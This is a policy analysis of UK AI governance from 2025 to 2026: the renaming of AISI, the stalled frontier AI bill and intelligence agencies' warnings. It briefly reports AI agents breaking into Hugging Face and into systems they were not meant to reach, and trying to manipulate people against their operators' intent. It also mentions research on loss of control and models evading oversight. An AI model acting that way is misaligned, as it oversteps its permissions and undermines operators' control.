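France hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul, on 10 and 11 February. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe, trustworthy and environmentally sustainable. Britain and the United States did not sign.

In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. They had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, gave a fellow peer the same explanation for not signing.

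The American vice-president, JD Vance, had different complaints. He warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Axios reported that he also said nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States did not explain its refusal to sign, but the Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons".

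Britain's explanation is plausible but weak. The Bletchley Declaration was also vague about governance, though it did single out cyber security and biotechnology, and the government of the day called it a landmark. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal might damage Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, was pleased, partly because it hoped to keep working closely with American partners. Downing Street insisted that the decision was "about our own national interest" and had nothing to do with the United States. Pressure from Washington is a reasonable guess, but the BBC did not report any American request.

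### What Kyle said in Munich

Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. He had told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress".

Kyle sounded much more worried in the speech itself, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that in 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every model it tested. He thought it almost certain that these abilities would keep improving, and that AI agents acting with little human instruction would bring new risks. Losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", he said, and "must be avoided at all costs".

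But he also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and assured companies that AISI's testing was "not a barrier to market access". The assurance was accurate, since AISI had never had the power to stop a release.

Kyle explained the change to Parliament on 24 February in a written statement and a letter to Onwurah. He said in the statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), and in the letter that it brought AISI "into line with public expectations" (Kyle, 2025).

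### The two remits compared

DSIT's November 2023 plan is the best guide to AISI's original purpose. The table compares the plan with what Kyle said in February 2025.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included, with help from defence scientists | Kept |
| Cyber attack | Included | Included, with help from the NCSC | Kept |
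| Fraud | Not named, though cyber crime was | Included, with the Home Office | Added |
| Child sexual abuse images | Not named | Included, with the Home Office | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to other DSIT programmes | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not named | Excluded | None in practice |
| Manipulation and harm to democracy | Included | Not named as a research area | Unclear at the time |
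| Loss of control | Included | Included in the speech, but missing from the press release | Kept |
| Open models | Included | AISI to take "a leading role" in testing them | Kept, with more emphasis |

The word "security" also changed its meaning. In 2023 DSIT had defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing almost any kind of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. Under those definitions, a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent is a safety problem, while a spy who steals the chatbot's weights is a security problem. Kyle used "security" to cover national security and crime, which included both problems, so much of what AISI had called safety research could continue under the new name.

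Bias is the clear exception to Kyle's claim about priorities. DSIT had planned for AISI to test models for biased answers and systemic discrimination, and to develop ways to check training data for bias. AISI had announced in its third progress report that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on the effects of AI on society. Bias and social effects were probably never AISI's main concern, but they were part of its job.

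Kyle also repeatedly ruled out work on freedom of speech, although DSIT had never asked AISI to do any. The closest work in the 2023 plan was research on large-scale disinformation campaigns. Vance had just told the Paris summit that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". Kyle may have wanted to reassure Washington that a British institute testing American models would not police their output.

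Many readers also thought that AISI had dropped loss of control. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, said that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". It came out the evening before Kyle's Munich speech, when journalists had the government's press release but not the full text of the speech. The release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyber attacks and crime but not loss of control. In the speech, however, Kyle said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He also warned Onwurah and Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves". As with the Action Plan a month earlier, the government had left one of its more serious worries out of the document most journalists would read first.

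### The new partners

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the department in charge of policing. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Earlier that month, the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for this purpose. Kyle said reports of such images to the Internet Watch Foundation had quadrupled in a year.

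This crime shows why AISI and the Home Office needed each other. An offender can train a downloaded image model on illegal pictures at home, where the developer can't intervene. AISI's researchers can work out how offenders alter the models and whether developers could make this harder. The Home Office can change the law so that the police can act against someone who has an altered model, even before they find any images. Offenders don't need frontier models for this, so the new team widened AISI's work to include less capable open models that criminals already had.

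AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on "dual-use" science, which is knowledge that can help people make either something useful, such as a vaccine, or a weapon. It would build on the NCSC's expertise in cyber attacks. DSIT had already written in 2023 that AISI would draw on defence and national security specialists, but Kyle named the partners and gave them much more emphasis.

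The government announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it the day before. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. AISI and Anthropic would continue their joint research on AI's abilities and security risks. The two sides might also work together on science, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. The government could use Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models at work. The agreement was voluntary and not legally binding, and did not commit the government to buying anything.

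The 2025 agreement did lead to business for Anthropic, though, which describes its later work on the government's assistant for job seekers as building on it. The same department was now promoting Anthropic's products in public services while its own institute looked for dangers in them. The new Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, had negotiated the deal, and there is no sign that AISI went easier on Anthropic because of it. But a damning test result would have been awkward for the minister who had signed the agreement.

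### Was it a retreat?

The timing supports the view that Britain changed the name to align itself with Donald Trump. Trump had cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January. Vance mocked the subject on Tuesday, and by Friday Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. Members of Congress were also trying to remove "Safety" from the name of the American institute. Axios noted a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would create a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". Meyer thought Britain's new strategy was to fall "into lockstep" with Trump.

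Kyle's defence strengthens this case. If AISI had always concentrated on security, it didn't need a new name to do its work, so the main purpose must have been to change how others saw it. The change was most likely to please the White House and the technology companies, and the companies also heard that testing would not delay their products. A new name can eventually affect the work too, because a researcher who wants to study whether chatbots worsen teenagers' loneliness will find it harder to get money from a security institute than from a safety institute.

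Defenders of the change can point to Bletchley, where governments were most worried about catastrophic harm, especially from hacking and biotechnology. Kyle kept both at the centre of AISI's work. A small institute can't study everything, and equality law already applies to a company that uses a biased AI system to choose its staff, but no other public body in Britain had a comparable team to test whether a new model could help somebody make a pathogen. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". In an ITN clip, Kyle said he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

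The change probably had a diplomatic advantage as well. AISI depended on the goodwill of American companies, whose government was now hostile to talk of AI safety. Those companies could more easily justify working with a foreign institute that tested whether their models could help someone make bioweapons than with one that judged whether their chatbots were prejudiced. If so, Kyle may have pleased Washington and protected the security work with the same decision. The two accounts conflict much less than their supporters suggest, because one is mostly about Kyle's motives and the other about the effects of the decision.

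The change also broadened AISI's remit in some respects. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the new role as broader because AISI would now look at fraud and child abuse as well as "the more existential risks". These are terrible crimes, but they are not the catastrophes that brought governments to Bletchley. Kyle removed one kind of everyday harm from AISI's remit and added two that were easier to describe as security.

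### The critics and the government's reply

Birtwistle made the main complaint about what AISI had lost. He told Meyer that bias, discrimination and invasion of privacy were well-established harms, and that the government no longer seemed to see bias as a priority. He feared that "a whole range of harms" would go unaddressed.

The government replied that the institute's work "won't change", and Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and DSIT's work on AI assurance. This answers the charge that ministers had lost all interest in bias, but he did not say that either programme would test new frontier models for it, as AISI could have done with its early access.

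The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had almost the opposite concern. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that this could itself endanger national security, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these dangers, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" might make the models look ready when they were not. She wanted independent evaluators, insulated from industry partnerships.

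Khlaaf's criticism went further than what Kyle had said about the defence laboratory. The laboratory's stated task was to assess what models could do, not to put them into service. AISI had also said from the beginning that it would never certify a model as safe. Her point about independence is harder to answer. AISI could test an unreleased model only if the company agreed, and it learned a lot from working closely with the people who built it. An evaluator fully insulated from industry would need a legal right to test models.

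Others in the industry liked the change. Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that it was a pragmatic approach to "tangible, immediate risks".

### Money, staff and research since 2025

Ministers did not cut AISI's budget, as they could have done if they had wanted to abandon AI safety quietly. The Conservatives had planned to keep its funding steady for the rest of the decade, and Camrose's figure of £400 million works out at around £65 million a year. AISI now puts its funding at £66 million a year, so Labour roughly kept to the Conservative plan. HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, but this was under Burnham's government and after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence of what Kyle intended in 2025.

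AISI has also grown. In early 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It now has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In 2026 it advertised for a chief research officer at a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*), which is very high for a civil service job.

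AISI's research suggests that it is still concerned about loss of control. Its research areas include alignment (making AI systems reliably behave as people intend), how to control systems that are not fully aligned, and whether models can copy themselves or evade human control. It also launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside alignment researchers. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told Greenberg that badly aligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* records that in January 2026 a peer quoted AISI's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and the minister said the government took such advice very seriously.

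Ordinary security research also continued. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme offering grants of up to £200,000 for research on subjects such as misuse and protecting critical systems from failure.

Even some of the research on society continued. Summerfield is still a research director, and AISI studies how AI might influence people's views and how society can withstand its effects. It has published in *Science* a large study of how chatbots persuade people. But bias is not among the research areas it lists, so that work seems to have ended.

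Kyle had said in Munich that the government could not discuss its test results in public, though it would share them with allies. But in December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, with overall findings from two years of testing. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said that AISI worked with developers to find and fix weaknesses in models "before they are widely used". AISI has also kept testing open models, as Kyle instructed, and in 2026 it compared leading Chinese open models with closed models on hacking.

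American companies have continued to give AISI early access to their models since the name change. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before Anthropic released them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

### The missing law

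The government has not given AISI the statutory basis it promised. Soon after the 2024 election, Kyle told large technology companies that the frontier AI bill would turn AISI into an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. In January 2025 DSIT was still promising to make it a statutory body. An arm's-length body is publicly funded, but ministers do not run it day to day, and if Parliament sets out its duties in law, a minister can't change them just by announcing it. No law defined AISI's name or remit, so Kyle could change both in Munich.

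In October 2025 the government neither promised AISI binding regulatory powers nor ruled them out. When a member of the Lords asked whether AISI would get such powers, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that AISI was committed to "rigorous, scientific research" and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems. Parallel Parliament records that in April 2026 Narayan described AISI's role as building evidence to inform the government's decisions.

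Some MPs thought this was no longer enough. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. The minister had just pointed to existing regulations and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. AISI had a team to study this kind of abuse, but it could not order a company to change its product.

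In July 2026 Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. This brought it closer to the prime minister, to whom its directors wrote directly in November, rather than putting it at arm's length. Adam Beaumont was AISI's director at the end of 2025, and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was director by September 2026. That month Jade Leung, who had helped build AISI's research teams, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

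Parliament has had some trouble getting answers from AISI. In July 2026, Byrne's committee asked to meet AISI staff for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. On 7 September, Byrne complained to de Zoete that the committee had waited almost two months for a reply, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

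## Why has the UK still not introduced a frontier AI bill?

Labour promised in 2024 to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. A dispute over copyright held the bill up for a while, and a crowded parliamentary timetable may have added a few months, but ministers' fear of upsetting American AI companies and the US government best explains the repeated delays.

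### From a manifesto to a consultation

In February 2024, when he was Labour's shadow technology secretary, Kyle told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that Labour would replace the companies' voluntary code with a statutory one. Developers would have to share their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. Labour's manifesto that June promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, as the law firm Harbottle & Lewis recounts in *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*.

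Labour weakened the promise as soon as it took office. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the laws they planned to pass in the coming session of Parliament, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) puts the titles of planned bills in square brackets, but gives none after this sentence. Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), counted more than 35 bills in the speech and noted that none was specifically about AI.

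Kyle still expected to move quickly. According to the Financial Times, he told large technology companies that summer that the bill would be narrow, and in November he said he would legislate in 2025. In its January response to Clifford, DSIT said it would consult on legislation to protect the public from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and gave "Spring 2025" as the delivery date. It also intended to make AISI a statutory body.

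After the consultation, DSIT would still have had to study the replies, draft the bill and find time for it in Parliament. In its January 2025 response, DSIT also wrote that the law would give companies "regulatory certainty" and so "help kickstart growth", an argument that ministers later reversed.

### How the bill slipped

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, which they had hoped to publish before Christmas. Its Labour sources said the government wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The consultation had still not begun by the end of spring.

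In June the Guardian reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one that would also deal with copyright. He could not have it ready before the next King's Speech, which delayed it until 2026 at the earliest.

A separate argument, about copyright, had become much louder than the one about safety. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, which infuriated musicians, authors and newspapers. In the Lords, peers repeatedly tried to amend a data bill to make AI companies disclose whose work they had used. Ministers wanted to pass the data bill without settling the matter, which they could defer to a later AI bill.

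This helped the data bill but made the safety law harder to pass. The short bill would have affected a handful of companies, several of which already let AISI test their models. The comprehensive bill needed a settlement between the AI and creative industries, and neither side was close to accepting one.

Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025 and Liz Kendall replaced him at DSIT. The comprehensive bill had been put off until the new parliamentary session, but the King's Speech that opened the session on 13 May 2026 did not include it. Officials resumed drafting in Starmer's last months as prime minister, but that work lapsed too. Burnham then abolished DSIT, which had promised the consultation and would have had to write the law. Its AI work is now split between two departments, and a new bill would probably need the agreement of both.

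### What the short bill would have required

The government has never published a draft, but ministers' statements and press reports give a fair idea of the short version.

| Provision | Evidence for it | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models | Manifesto and King's Speech | A public promise without details |
| Developers hand models to AISI for testing | Guardian reports in 2025 | Never confirmed in a published plan |
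| Companies' voluntary promises become binding | Kyle's remarks to companies in 2024 | Reported, and consistent with what he said in opposition |
| AISI becomes a statutory body | Response to Clifford | A published intention |
| Developers disclose their test data | Kyle in opposition | Missing from the January 2025 promise |

The central duty was to give models to AISI, but ministers did not say what kind of access they meant. A company might give AISI an account on the company's servers, so that AISI could send the model requests but not change it. It might let AISI use a version without safeguards, or it might hand over the weights, which would allow the most thorough tests but create another copy for spies to steal. Ministers also did not say how powerful a model had to be for the duty to apply, how much time AISI would get, or what would happen to a company that refused.

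The most important unknown is whether AISI or a minister could have delayed a release. Nothing in the reports suggests that the short bill included such a power. Without it, the bill would have ensured that the government knew about a dangerous model before the public could use it, but the company would still have decided whether to release it.

### What this would have meant for an open or foreign developer

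Suppose a company planned to publish the weights of a new frontier model in March. The short bill would have required it to give the model to AISI first, perhaps in January. If AISI found that the model gave good advice on making a nerve agent once its safeguards were removed, it would have told the company and ministers. The company might still have published the weights, but its executives could not have claimed afterwards that they did not know about the danger, and hospitals and the police would have had a few weeks' warning.

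A testing law would have improved safety most for models planned for open release, because the developer of a closed model can still correct it after launch. But ministers never described the law as one about open models.

A frontier AI bill would still have missed many open models. Most open models trail the frontier, so a threshold high enough to exempt small companies would also have exempted these models. People also constantly alter open models and publish the results. If the law had covered only the original developer, nobody would have had to test a version that someone else had made more dangerous. Extending it to everyone who altered a powerful model might have meant that a university lab needed AISI's attention every time it ran an experiment.

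Whether foreign developers complied with a UK law would have depended largely on what they had to lose in Britain. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many paying customers in the country. A court could have fined any of them, so they would probably have complied. A Chinese company with no British staff or customers could have ignored the law and posted its model's weights on a foreign website, where people in Britain could still have downloaded them.

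### Why ministers held back

The best-supported explanation for the delay in 2025 is that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. Trump took office a week after DSIT made its January promise, and within about a month ministers had postponed the bill, declined to sign the Paris declaration and renamed AISI. The Guardian's sources were anonymous, but their account fits this sequence well.

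The explanation that the UK is waiting for Washington fits late 2026 less well. Describing his plans to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Burnham said that AI companies lacked guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A prime minister who can use the president's own language to ask for limits on AI is no longer simply waiting for Washington to decide. He may still prefer a global agreement because the United States would help to write it.

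Ministers had tied the AI bill to copyright, which explains the delay in the year after June 2025. In autumn 2026, Narayan used copyright in a new argument against a bill. At Labour's conference, he said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

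The lawyers in Breese's article disagreed. John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had to abandon its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

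That case shows why Narayan's argument is not a good reason to do without a bill. Copyright may push developers to train their models elsewhere, but it has nothing to do with whether a model trained in California is safe for people in Britain to use. The government was also trying to remove both obstacles he relied on. It was promoting AI Growth Zones to supply the electricity and data centres, and in January 2025 it had promised a "competitive copyright regime" for the AI industry. If those policies succeed, the ban he described will no longer exist.

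Lack of parliamentary time is a weaker explanation, because ministers could have found the time if they had wanted the law badly enough. The 2024 programme had 35 bills, so some legislation had to wait, but the session lasted almost two years and the AI bill was supposed to be short. Ministers also left it out of the new programme they drew up in May 2026.

By 2026 ministers were more worried about losing access to models. Some months into the year, the White House stopped British officials from testing advanced American models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that it had reversed this by 11 October. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and Washington to "retain access" for AISI. The talks took place at the United Nations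 in New York and at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

This episode makes the fear easier to understand, but it also weakens the argument that avoiding a law keeps the access safe. When the White House imposed the block, Britain had no frontier AI law and had asked American companies only for what they had agreed to, yet its officials were still shut out. Even if Britain had imposed a testing duty, a company that had to choose between a British statute and an American order would almost certainly have obeyed the order.

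Ministers also doubted that one country could do much about a global technology. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs on 7 September that the systems crossed borders and that "no country can address them alone". This is true, but it cannot explain why the government changed its mind, because the leading companies were already mostly American when Labour wrote its manifesto, and Kyle still promised a national law. By 2026 the companies had become more powerful and the US government less predictable, so annoying either was riskier. That concern is evident in the postponement of February 2025, the talks of October 2026 and the arguments ministers made that December, while the other explanations each cover only part of the period.

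### The pressure for a law in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face gave MPs a concrete case to ask about. In her letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah asked whether companies had to report such incidents. She also asked how confident ministers were that developers tested their models properly before release, and whether the government was considering new statutory requirements.

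In a statement three days later, Narayan acknowledged that over the summer AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had got into systems they were not supposed to reach or tried to persuade people to do things their operators had not intended. But he stressed that all the incidents had happened in test or development environments, some of them badly set up. He said that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them.

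He meant this to be reassuring, but it strengthens the case for regulation. If some of the world's richest technology companies did not take precautions that were already known, advice was not enough. The short bill was not necessarily the answer, because it was about testing models before release, and these agents escaped during testing, before release. Sending more models to AISI would also have carried some risk, since it had an incident of its own. A law that responded to the events of summer 2026 would have to cover how companies contain models during development.

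Other parliamentarians wanted different laws. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September that the law on AI was "patchy and confused" and let the companies that build AI systems pass liability to those who use them. It called for immediate action, but its examples were about facial recognition, the profiling of prisoners and unfair discipline at work. Most of these involve AI far less capable than frontier models. A day later, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

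One short bill could not have met all these demands. Introducing Kyle's testing duty that autumn would have disappointed the human rights committee, which wanted protection from ordinary AI systems, and Sobel's supporters, who wanted some research to stop. These disagreements made it easier for the government to do nothing, but they hardly excuse it. Labour had promised a specific law for specific companies, and it could have passed that law while debate over the other demands continued.

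Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach to regulation, apparently after hearing that Narayan had written to his cabinet colleagues on the subject. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had sent no such letter, and enclosed an article he had published in the Times. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which could include a bill but does not commit the government to one.

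In October he told Parliament that ministers were considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, against some AI risks. He did not announce a frontier AI bill. Byrne's committee concluded in November that ministers needed legal powers to access models.

Burnham came closer to the committee's position on 30 November, at least in what he wanted companies to do. He set out four principles: humans should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts should check how well developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether companies would follow them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered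 that he had spoken to the leading companies directly, and that some people in the industry had said that "intervention is needed".

Burnham wanted to turn the principles into a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. But Britain would still need a national law, because a treaty does not generally bind private companies there until Parliament passes an act to give it effect. If Burnham gets the binding rules he wants, his government will have to write something like the frontier AI bill that the UK has still not introduced.

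### Reynolds and Byrne

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, appeared on the BBC programme on which Kyle had in 2024 promised a statutory code. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported his view that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. He warned the BBC that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result.

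*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds said making independent testing before release a legal duty would be counter-productive. He said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that much of the AI race was between the United States and China. He thought that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials also feared that AISI would lose its early access to American models if the UK created a new regulator.

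Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds's two claims are in tension, because a British law with no power over OpenAI would give it no reason to withdraw. The best way to reconcile them is to say that Britain can control what companies sell to British customers but not what they build. A law might then prevent a British hospital from using the best model while a hacker in another country kept using it to attack the hospital. Ministers are right to worry about this.

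The European Union offers some evidence of how likely this is. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for meeting these duties and went on selling their models there. Meta refused to sign. A year earlier it had withheld from the EU an open model that could interpret images, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable. Companies sometimes withhold a model, but most leading developers have accepted rules stricter than anything in Kyle's short bill. Britain has a much smaller market than the EU and less bargaining power, which is a reason to keep its demands modest.

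A duty to let AISI test models would be modest, since the leading American companies mostly do this already and get free advice from some of the best testers in the world. The law would mainly affect a company that had decided to refuse. The concern that a law would reduce AISI's early access is more serious, because companies may tell an enforcer less than they tell a scientific partner. Parliament could reduce that risk, but not remove it, by keeping AISI as a scientific body and giving another body the power to punish companies.

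The government's own actions also weakened Reynolds's claim that Britain could not act alone. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government had tabled a clause for the cyber security bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

Byrne's principle already applies in other industries. A foreign drug company has to satisfy the British regulator before it can sell a medicine in Britain, even if it makes the medicine in Switzerland. The principle should work for closed models too, since their developers want British customers and Britain can cut off their access to the market. Byrne's argument is the stronger one on this point, provided that the terms are light enough that companies would rather meet them than leave.

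But a developer that publishes its weights may not be selling anything. Britain could forbid companies to use an untested open model in their products, and most would obey. Terms of sale set by Parliament would not stop a fraudster from downloading the same file at home. Byrne's approach would therefore give Britain more control over models that their developers can still correct or withdraw than over those that nobody can recall.

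## Where did security officials' concerns go?

Most of these concerns stayed with the officials who had raised them. Between 2024 and 2026 the intelligence agencies and AISI kept warning about AI, at first mainly about hacking and later about terrorism, biological weapons and loss of control. They said much less in public about open release, which was a separate warning in the 2023 assessments. They may have worried about it less or discussed it in secret, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

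### What the agencies published

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected most of the increase to come from familiar methods that AI made easier. A fraudster could write a convincing email in a language he barely spoke, and a ransomware gang could more quickly find the stolen files its victim would pay most to protect. The NCSC thought that more advanced uses, such as generating malware that security software fails to detect, would mostly be limited to well-resourced states for the time being. It made no separate judgement on open models, but it expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools to less skilled ones.

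Open models did come up in the NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The analysts expected most attackers, apart from the most capable states, to adapt commercial and open-source models. They judged that releases of capable open-source models likely made it easier for both attackers and defenders to build similar models and specialised tools. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent.

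Four months after the Action Plan, a security agency was still publicly linking open models to hacking. Its warning was milder than the one in 2023. The analysts did not repeat that a release is permanent, or ask developers or ministers to act. When ministers announced the Meta-funded fellowship two months later, they did not mention the assessment.

Another of the NCSC's forecasts now looks wrong. Its analysts thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to direct them, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction.

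The *National Security Strategy* of June 2025 is weaker evidence of what officials thought, because it sets out ministers' policy rather than a forecast. It presented AI partly as a tool for Britain's enemies and partly as a technology in which the country needed its own capabilities, much as Clifford had argued. Open release was not one of its themes.

That October, Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, raised a different danger, that autonomous AI systems might escape human control. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) first described near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from other states, and said that terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance. On autonomous AI, he said that he was not predicting a Hollywood film plot and was generally optimistic about technology, but he thought MI5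 would be reckless to ignore the possibility. Eight months earlier, journalists had concluded from AISI's new name that Britain was no longer much concerned about AI running amok.

In April 2026, ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but new AI models were starting to do work that once needed rare expertise. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published his own letter in the Financial Times at about the same time. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), AISI had just found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Mythos is a closed model, so Anthropic could still decide who used it.

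McCallum's next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, was more urgent. According to Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, he said terrorists were already exploiting AI to improve their ability to attack, and he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reports that he also warned that extremists might use AI to develop biological weapons. AI was still only one of the speech's subjects, alongside Russia, Iran and a 13-year-old right-wing extremist whom MI5 had investigated.

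| Statement | Main AI risk | Stated confidence | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | More cyber attacks, with greater impact | Almost certain | No separate judgement |
| NCSC, May 2025 | More frequent and intense attacks, and wider access to AI hacking tools | Almost certain for the first, highly likely for the second | Likely to make similar models and tools easier to build |
| National Security Strategy, June 2025 | Use by hostile states and criminals, and dependence on foreign technology | No probabilities | Not a theme |
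| MI5, October 2025 | Misuse by terrorists and states, and loss of control | Misuse already under way, loss of control only a possibility | Not singled out |
| MI5, October 2026 | Terrorist attacks, cyber attacks and biological weapons | Some terrorist use already under way, biological weapons a possibility | No remark known |

The NCSC gave probabilities because its analysts had studied one question over a fixed period. McCallum was describing what MI5 had seen and what it was preparing for, so nobody can score his speeches the same way. His warnings became more specific between 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't show how much MI5 thought the danger had grown.

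### How a warning travels

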